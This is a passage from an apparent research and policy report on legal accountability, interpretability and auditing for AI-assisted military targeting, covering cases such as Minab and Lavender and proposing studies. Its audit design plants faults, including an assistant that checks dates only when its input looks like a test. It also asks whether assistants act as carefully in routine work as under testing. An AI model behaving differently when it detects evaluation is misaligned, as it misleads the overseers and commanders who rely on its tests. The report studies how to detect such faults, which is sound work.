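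The analyst's statement that the munition misidentifies one civilian lorry in eight on unpaved roads would be a technical report of this kind. If the commander read it and launched over a dirt track without asking about the traffic, a prosecutor would certainly use the report as evidence. A note that a feature labelled "ruts" was active in some pictures would be much weaker evidence, since few commanders could tell from it that anything was wrong. Forwarding 400 such notes would not help either. An interpretability finding is a useful warning only if the analyst states the likely error, the conditions in which it occurs and how sure they are.

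This could discourage people from asking. A commander who never requests the study leaves no memo for a prosecutor to find, and a developer who avoids writing down a weakness may also keep a sale it would otherwise lose. Article 28 of the Rome Statute reduces this incentive because failing to ask can itself be negligent, but the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the statute. The ICC can still try their nationals for crimes committed on the territory of members such as Ukraine.

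A ministry can reduce the incentive further by making the examination compulsory, so that no individual chooses whether to know. It can also follow the US Air Force, which promises some witnesses in aviation safety investigations that it will not use their statements to discipline them, and holds a separate inquiry for legal purposes. And a warning helps a commander who acts on it. If the brigade had moved its rectangle to a paved road because of the memo, the memo would be good evidence that the brigade took care.

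### The Patriot shootings and Lavender

In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, using criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles worldwide. The Patriot crew believed they were firing in self-defence. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many training exercises.

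So the army had reason to expect trouble, even if the crew did not. The investigators could also read the classification criteria and work out why a Tornado met them, which they would not be able to do with a neural network.

Much less is certain about Israel's Lavender system. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, summarises both sides. The allegations come from six unnamed intelligence officers, whom Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. The Israeli army acknowledges that Lavender exists, but says it is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The army also called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact".

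According to the +972 report, officers checked a sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, found that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly, and then approved its wide use. That figure is disputed, but if it is correct, the commanders had a measured error rate before they acted. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people the system reportedly marked would have been marked wrongly, though this does not mean that there were 3,700 wrongful attacks. An investigator would need the record of that check and of who saw the result. The Cove observes that even if the army's procedures were adequate, it has not documented them well enough to withstand independent review.

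### What is known about Minab

There are many accounts of the American strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, but no published inquiry. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that investigators submitted their findings in April to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. The Pentagon had still not released them by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg's reporting and a United Nations inquiry. Two other claims come from American news reports as relayed by foreign state media. Iran's Press TV cites CNN in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), and Russia's RT cites Bloomberg in a summary reposted as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing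 of Iranian Girls School* (2026).

| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Two American cruise missiles hit the school | UN fact-finding mission | Well supported; the first American damage assessments also indicated US responsibility, but President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to convince him |
| 157 people died, 123 of them children | UN mission | Iranian state media gave a total of 182 |
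| Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed people, to CNN and Bloomberg | Consistent accounts, but no published document |
| In 2019 an analyst noted that the site was a school, using a tool with no link to the official target database | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg | Allegation |
| Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated | CNN, as relayed by Press TV | Allegation |
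| Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg | Allegation |

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

If the accounts of outdated records are right, an investigator could find the main cause by checking dates in a database, without any interpretability research. It is harder to decide whose knowledge counts. If an analyst's note was in an unconnected tool, the commander did not have that information, although the note suggests that the Pentagon failed to organise its intelligence. A warning on the commander's screen would be much stronger evidence of notice. The log of such warnings, and of who dismissed them, may therefore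 be more important than anything inside Maven.

CNN's sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment. An American official replied that the independent inquiry had replaced that stage. Officers who were still planning strikes could not learn from any findings they were not allowed to see, or be put on notice by them.

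### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026, *Tech Policy Press*) describes a 2024 attack in Ukraine in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut. The claim that AI identified the targets comes from the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If civilians had been there, an investigator would have had no trouble showing that the users expected the drones to kill everyone in the area.

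In July 2026, a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had reportedly programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. Forensic analysts found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that a court could convict anyone for such an unforeseeable death, because the operators had chosen a type of target rather than a particular victim.

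Analysts can identify a chip from a drone's wreckage, but to find out why the drone flew where it did, they would need the pictures its network received. The explosion usually destroys those pictures, and a jammed drone cannot transmit them before it explodes.

### Running the attack again

Suppose the brigade's munition did transmit its pictures before it hit the dairy lorry. The investigator checks the digital fingerprint of the weights and runs the pictures through the same version of the network, preferably on the same type of chip. The new score should closely match the one in the log. If the logged score is 0.93 and the new one is 0.71, the investigator has the wrong software or the wrong pictures, and should find out which before going further.

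The investigator can then change one thing at a time, with these invented results.

| Change | Score for "military truck" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| Asphalt in place of the dirt track | 0.61 |
| Another stretch of dirt track | 0.92 |
| Plain roof in place of the canvas one | 0.84 |
| "Ruts" feature suppressed | 0.64 |
| Random feature of similar strength suppressed | 0.93 |

The munition dives only when the score is above 0.9, so it would have ignored this lorry if the lorry had been on asphalt or had a plain roof. Both the track and the roof were necessary for the strike, and an investigator cannot tell from the network's arithmetic which one to blame. The track is more important to the inquiry because the analyst had warned about it. In another case, either of two cues might be enough to keep the score above 0.9. Changing them one at a time would then make both look irrelevant, so the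 investigator also has to change them together.

An investigator who tries hundreds of features will probably find a few that happen to lower the score for this one picture. Repeating the test on pictures of other lorries helps to rule those out. Hindsight is also a risk, because a commander could hardly have known before launch about a fault that takes engineers six weeks and the fatal picture to discover.

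Sometimes knowing the cause adds little to the legal case. According to the half-page briefing, the munition would probably hit a civilian lorry, and a court could judge the decision to launch on that prediction alone. Knowing the cause still helps in deciding whether to retrain the network or withdraw the other munitions.

Replaying the assistant is harder because it chooses words partly at random. If the staff recorded those random choices and the whole input, engineers may be able to reproduce its answer exactly. Otherwise they can only run it many times and estimate how likely that answer was. For example, the assistant might propose the same rectangle in 62 of 100 runs with the three-week-old report and in 9 of 100 without it. That would be good evidence that the report mattered, but not proof that it caused the particular answer the commander received.

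### What the brigade must keep

The Cove proposes that each AI-derived strike have a review record listing the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. An investigator could use the record to learn who relied on what, but would also need the inputs to rerun the model.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A frozen copy of each model, with its fingerprint, threshold and settings | Which system acted, and whether a replay is valid |
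| The munition's pictures, scores, positions and times | What it detected and when it committed to the dive |
| The assistant's instructions, reports in their original order, random settings and answers | Why it proposed the rectangle |
| A copy of the target database as it stood that day, with the date of each entry | Whether newer information existed |
| Test reports, interpretability findings and briefings, with the names of those who received them | What the commander knew |
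| Requests for information, and any refusals | What the commander tried to find out |
| Warnings on screen, and who dismissed them | Whether anyone had notice |
| Orders, traffic estimates, legal advice and the radio log | What people decided, and whether they could have stopped the attack |
| Earlier mistakes, and what the brigade did about them | Whether it should have acted sooner |

The brigade has to keep these records even for attacks that appear successful, because reports of civilian deaths can arrive months later. By then a hosted model may be gone, unless the contract requires the supplier to preserve it. The findings on the Minab strike were still unpublished after 237 days, which is longer than the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Anthropic's products.

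Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon that prevents a state from tracing responsibility is probably incompatible with IHL. That standard seems too strict if it applies to every munition that destroys its own recorder, since an artillery shell keeps no records either. But most of the records in the table exist before launch, so a state should still have them after the munition is destroyed.

Outside investigators usually depend on the state to share its records. The campaign group Article 36 wants states to disclose their AI-targeting functions and any harm these cause (Guyot and Moyes, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, 2026). A state that refuses to publish classified logs could at least deposit the logs' digital fingerprints with an independent body on the day of each attack. If it later opened the logs to a court, the judges could check whether anyone had altered them since.

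## Research that would narrow the gaps

An investigator can spend six weeks finding out why a munition hit a dairy lorry, but a commander needs to know about the weapon's weaknesses before launching it. Interpretability research could reveal more of them in time. Closing other gaps in a commander's knowledge would require better tests, contracts that give engineers access to a model, training for officers, or a decision by states about the law. The table ranks the main gaps by how much closing each one would probably change the brigade commander's decision.

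| Open question | What would narrow it | What the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is each strike on a vehicle a separate attack? | A legal decision by states | Whether the brigade may launch at all |
| 2. Will the measured error rates hold in terrain or weather that nobody tested? | Interpretability, with new tests to check its predictions | Whether to launch, wait or choose another road |
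| 3. Is the assistant as careful in routine work as in tests? | Interpretability, and tests that the assistant cannot recognise | Whether the staff must check every proposal from scratch |
| 4. Does either model have a fault that nobody has thought of? | Audits by people with access to the weights and training data | Whether to use the model |
| 5. Do earlier findings still apply after an update? | Retesting, and change records from the supplier | Whether the old briefing is still valid |
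| 6. Do officers decide better when they know the findings? | Experiments with officers, then training | What to put in the briefing |

The legal question comes first because the answer can rule out a launch however well the network performs. On the ICRC's view, the brigade probably should not launch even over the supply base, and no experiment can show whether that view is right.

A count of civilian traffic would often matter more than anything engineers could learn about the network, but the brigade needs a drone rather than a research programme to get one. For a hosted model, a contract that provides the weights would help more than a better way of analysing them.

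Researchers could work on the other five questions through four studies that don't require a real weapon. The numbers in the study designs are proposals.

### Predicting failures in new terrain

Researchers could train twelve vehicle-recognition networks, each with a different kind of terrain, such as desert, snow or rice fields, left out of its training pictures. Six teams of analysts would then predict each network's false-alarm rate in the terrain left out of its training. For each network, two teams would get only the ordinary test results, two could also test the network on altered pictures, and two would have all this and the network's weights. The teams would rotate so that each worked with each kind of evidence on four networks, which would keep differences in team skill from biasing the comparison. All the teams would see a few unlabelled pictures of the new terrain and have the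 same number of hours.

The measure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual false-alarm rates. The important comparison is between teams with the weights and teams with altered pictures, because it isolates what access to the weights adds. The study succeeds if the teams with the weights have an average gap at least a quarter smaller and predict better in at least ten of the twelve terrains. If the weights made no difference, those teams would predict better in that many terrains only about 2 per cent of the time.

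Researchers should also compare the analysts' predictions with those of a simple formula that extrapolates from the test results, since analysts who can't beat it add nothing. Besides measuring errors in percentage points, they should count how many launches each kind of evidence would have wrongly approved under a given rule, such as launching only when the predicted rate is below 3 per cent.

### Finding planted faults

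AuditBench measured how well an AI agent finds behaviours planted in a civilian language model when it is allowed ten guesses. A military version would use 60 copies of a vehicle recogniser and 60 of an assistant that proposes targets, and half the copies of each would have a planted fault. One recogniser might rely on the text that a certain drone prints on its footage, and one assistant might check dates only when the file it is given looks like a test. The clean copies would need as much further training as the faulty ones, because otherwise auditors could detect the extra training without finding the fault.

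Human auditors submit one report on each copy, naming at most one fault and explaining how to reproduce it. Some auditors have only the model's outputs, others also have the weights, and a third group has the training data as well. A copy with no planted fault may still have a real one, so a reported fault counts as a false alarm only if testers cannot reproduce it on fresh inputs.

For each type of model, success means finding at least 24 of the 30 planted faults with no false alarms on the 30 clean copies. Zero false alarms in 30 clean copies would support an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the auditors' false-alarm rate. The detection rate would remain uncertain, because finding 24 of 30 faults is compatible with a true rate between about 61 and 92 per cent.

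Even good auditors would be wrong about many of the models they flagged if faults were rare. Suppose 5 per cent of models have a serious fault, and auditors detect 80 per cent of those but also flag 10 per cent of sound models. The share of flagged models that are really faulty is then

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

A ministry should therefore have testers confirm an alarm before it withdraws a weapon.

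### Briefing officers

A finding that predicts failures may not improve commanders' decisions. To test this, researchers could randomly assign 600 serving officers to three groups. Each officer would accept or reject 20 proposed attacks, with time to question a staff. A panel of lawyers and intelligence analysts would decide beforehand which ten proposals are sound. All the officers would receive half a page of test results. For one group, the half-page would also include a finding about the network's internal workings, such as its reliance on wheel ruts. For another, it would include an equally technical but irrelevant fact, to check whether any technical detail makes officers more cautious.

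Some of the bad proposals should involve ruts, and others should have an unrelated defect, such as an outdated report. Otherwise the study would not detect the kind of distraction seen in the flat-price experiments.

Suppose officers with test results alone reject 50 per cent of bad proposals and 20 per cent of good ones, while officers who also have the finding reject 70 and 40 per cent. The second group is more cautious but slightly worse at telling bad proposals from good ones. Psychologists measure this ability with *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of bad proposals rejected, *F* is the share of good ones rejected, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve. Here *d*′ is 0.84 for the first group and 0.78 for the second. If the second group had rejected only 20 per cent of good proposals, its *d*′ would have been 1.37.

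The study would succeed if officers given the finding reject at least ten percentage points more of the bad proposals than either other group, and if the data rule out that they also reject five points or more extra of the good ones. Two hundred officers per group would probably be enough for that, if officers reject about a fifth of good proposals and each officer's answers are only weakly correlated with one another (*ρ* = 0.1).

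### Checking findings after an update

After an update, the network may stop relying on wheel ruts, which would make the commander's briefing wrong. Or it may still rely on them but represent them by a different pattern of activity. The briefing would then still be right, but an onboard monitor that checks for the old pattern would no longer work.

Researchers would start with 20 findings they have confirmed by experiment, some about a recogniser and some about an assistant. They would then make nine updates to each model, from compressing it for a smaller chip to retraining it on winter pictures or new intelligence files. After each update, one team would spend a day on a quick check, such as suppressing the old "ruts" feature and comparing the scores. Another team would repeat the full investigation without seeing the first team's results.

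The first measure is the share of findings that survive each kind of update. The second is how well the quick check identifies the findings that are overturned. A ministry could rely on the check if it caught at least 95 per cent of overturned findings and wrongly flagged no more than a fifth of the others. To demonstrate 95 per cent, the check would have to catch 59 overturned findings without missing one, and more if findings tend to be overturned together. Reaching that number is feasible if each update overturns about a third of the 20 findings. If almost no findings survive, engineers will have to repeat the whole investigation after every update, and interpretability will be too slow for a supplier that updates its model every month.

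### What existing programmes do

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme (*AIQ*) aims for mathematical guarantees about when a model's capabilities will appear and when they will not. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, said in a 2026 keynote, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that current evaluation offers "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), some contractors develop theories that predict a model's outputs, and Kitware, a software company with a $3.7 million contract, tests those predictions on full-size models. The programme has two 18-month phases. Another contractor, SRI International, received its award in May 2025, so its contract could run until 2028.

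*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), one of the AIQ-funded results, estimates a model's score on a long test by comparing a few of its answers with those of other models. On one collection of 45 models and 16 tasks, the method had an average error of 7 percentage points using a single answer per task, compared with 8 points for simply marking eight answers. On another collection, with eight answers each, the method's error was 11 points and simple marking's was 9. The method could reduce the number of answers needed to retest an assistant after an update. But it predicts the score on a known test and uses only outputs, so it does not answer the question about new terrain.

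SABER, a programme to build a team that attacks military AI as an enemy would, is more like the audit study. DARPA's *SABER* states that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". According to the programme's 2025 list of questions and answers, the team will get different amounts of information about its target in different exercises, so the results should show how much access helps. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a two-year plan with four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against ground vehicles and then exercises against drones. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. If the schedule started then, the drone exercises would begin around March 2027. An attack either works or fails, so SABER will probably reveal little about how often auditors raise false alarms.

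DARPA's ASIMOV programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous system can cope with it. When DARPA (2024) announced the seven contractors, the programme's manager said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* gives the programme's length as 24 months, so it should be close to its end.

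*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a benchmark can reveal. DARPA funded the work, and Kitware, one of the ASIMOV contractors, took part. The researchers tested a simulated drone that searches for targets such as mobile radars, using 215 situations. The drone classified vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilians, even in easy situations. The researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

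A commander would need to read the benchmark's score alongside its separate confidence figure, because tasks that the drone fails are left out of the score and lower only the confidence. In the paper's worked example, a drone that passes every task scores 30 with full confidence, while one that fails the easiest task scores 50 with about 67 per cent confidence, so someone who saw only the score would prefer the drone that failed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) likewise calls behavioural benchmarks "necessary, though insufficient" for language models that advise commanders.

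AI Forge, which DARPA launched with the US National Science Foundation in June 2026, is the best match for the terrain and update studies. DARPA's roadmap, *AI Forge* (2026), calls for causal findings that let operators "accurately predict, explain, and audit" a model's behaviour, explanations suited to each user's role, and "diff testing" between versions of a model. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the challenges for the programme's second cycle, starting with predicting failures early enough to act. These were still plans in August 2026, when GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Projects last twelve months, and the first cycle capped each budget at $1.5 million.

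The British government's research agency ARIA runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists specialists in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, among the programme's teams. In a smaller European effort on the terrain problem, TNO has worked on grouping a recogniser's errors by surroundings.

### Interpretable designs and proofs

A proof can cover more cases than any test. Suppose part of a very small network computes a score of 2*a* − 3*b* from the brightness of two pixels, and engineers want to know what happens when *a* varies between 0.4 and 0.5 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.2. The score must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the engineers know, without testing any pictures, that none in that range can reach the munition's threshold of 0.9. A program can carry such ranges through a larger network layer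 by layer, but they tend to widen at each step until they are too wide to be useful for a proof.

Stating what to prove is harder. Engineers can mathematically define every picture that differs from a given one by at most 2 per cent in brightness, but nobody has such a definition for every picture of a farmer's lorry in snow. A proof about brightness therefore doesn't show how the system will behave in new terrain.

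Proofs suit the simpler software around the network much better. Engineers could prove that the munition's control program never permits a dive outside the rectangle or after forty minutes, whatever score the network produces. The commander would then know where and for how long the munition may strike, provided its clock and position readings are correct. An enemy who falsifies the satellite signal could still send the munition to the wrong road.

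Networks that classify through named features could allow more meaningful proofs about targets, such as "no dive unless the vehicle has a mounted gun". But if the network mistook a crane for a gun, the munition could hit the crane without breaking the rule. *What You See Is What You Certify* identified this weakness in 2026. Tying each feature to one small patch of the image would let testers measure how often such mistakes occur. If this design loses little accuracy, a developer should use it in the munition's successor and compare it with an ordinary network in the terrain study.

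### Objections to doing this research

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have reason to worry that better interpretability would make the weapons seem acceptable. Sponsors of interpretability research want wider use of AI. DARPA (2026) announced its AI Forge programme with the hypothesis that such research can speed adoption by industry and federal agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also argues that interpretability could reduce barriers to adoption. A minister could cite a study of wheel ruts as evidence that the army understands its munition, even though the study covered only one weakness.

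Research can also produce grounds for refusing a weapon, as REBAR did for its drone, but that reply is only convincing if somebody is free to refuse. Researchers could insist that the ministry commit publicly, in advance, to which result would keep the weapon out of service. The case for a ban also rests partly on grounds that don't depend on findings about a network, such as the view that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Someone who wants a ban only because the weapons are unpredictable should be willing to reconsider if the weapons become predictable.

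This research could also improve weapons. Once the developer knows that the network relies on dirt tracks, it can retrain the network to recognise army trucks on asphalt. That would probably spare some farmers, but an army may use a better weapon more often. If the false-alarm rate falls by half and the brigade flies three times as many missions over similar traffic, the number of false matches rises by half.

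Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that civilian advances in AI are easy to repurpose, so refusing to do the research would not keep the methods from armed forces. A researcher who wants to limit the military benefit could work on the audit and officer studies, which help people reject bad weapons and bad proposals, instead of directly improving a recogniser's accuracy.

Secrecy is the most practical of the three objections. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that classified funding can limit what university laboratories publish and who they collaborate with. The American programmes have partly addressed this. DARPA intends to make ASIMOV's tools public, and AI Forge expects projects to release their results under permissive open-source licences, although only American citizens and permanent residents may lead the projects.

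A ministry has good reason to keep findings about a particular weapon secret, because an enemy could exploit them. Researchers could publish their methods and their success rates on stand-in models without revealing those findings. The ministry could then share the findings with its commanders, legal reviewers, investigators and any ally that buys the weapon. Civilians at risk from the weapon would not see them, so they would depend on an inspector who has security clearance and does not answer to the ministry.
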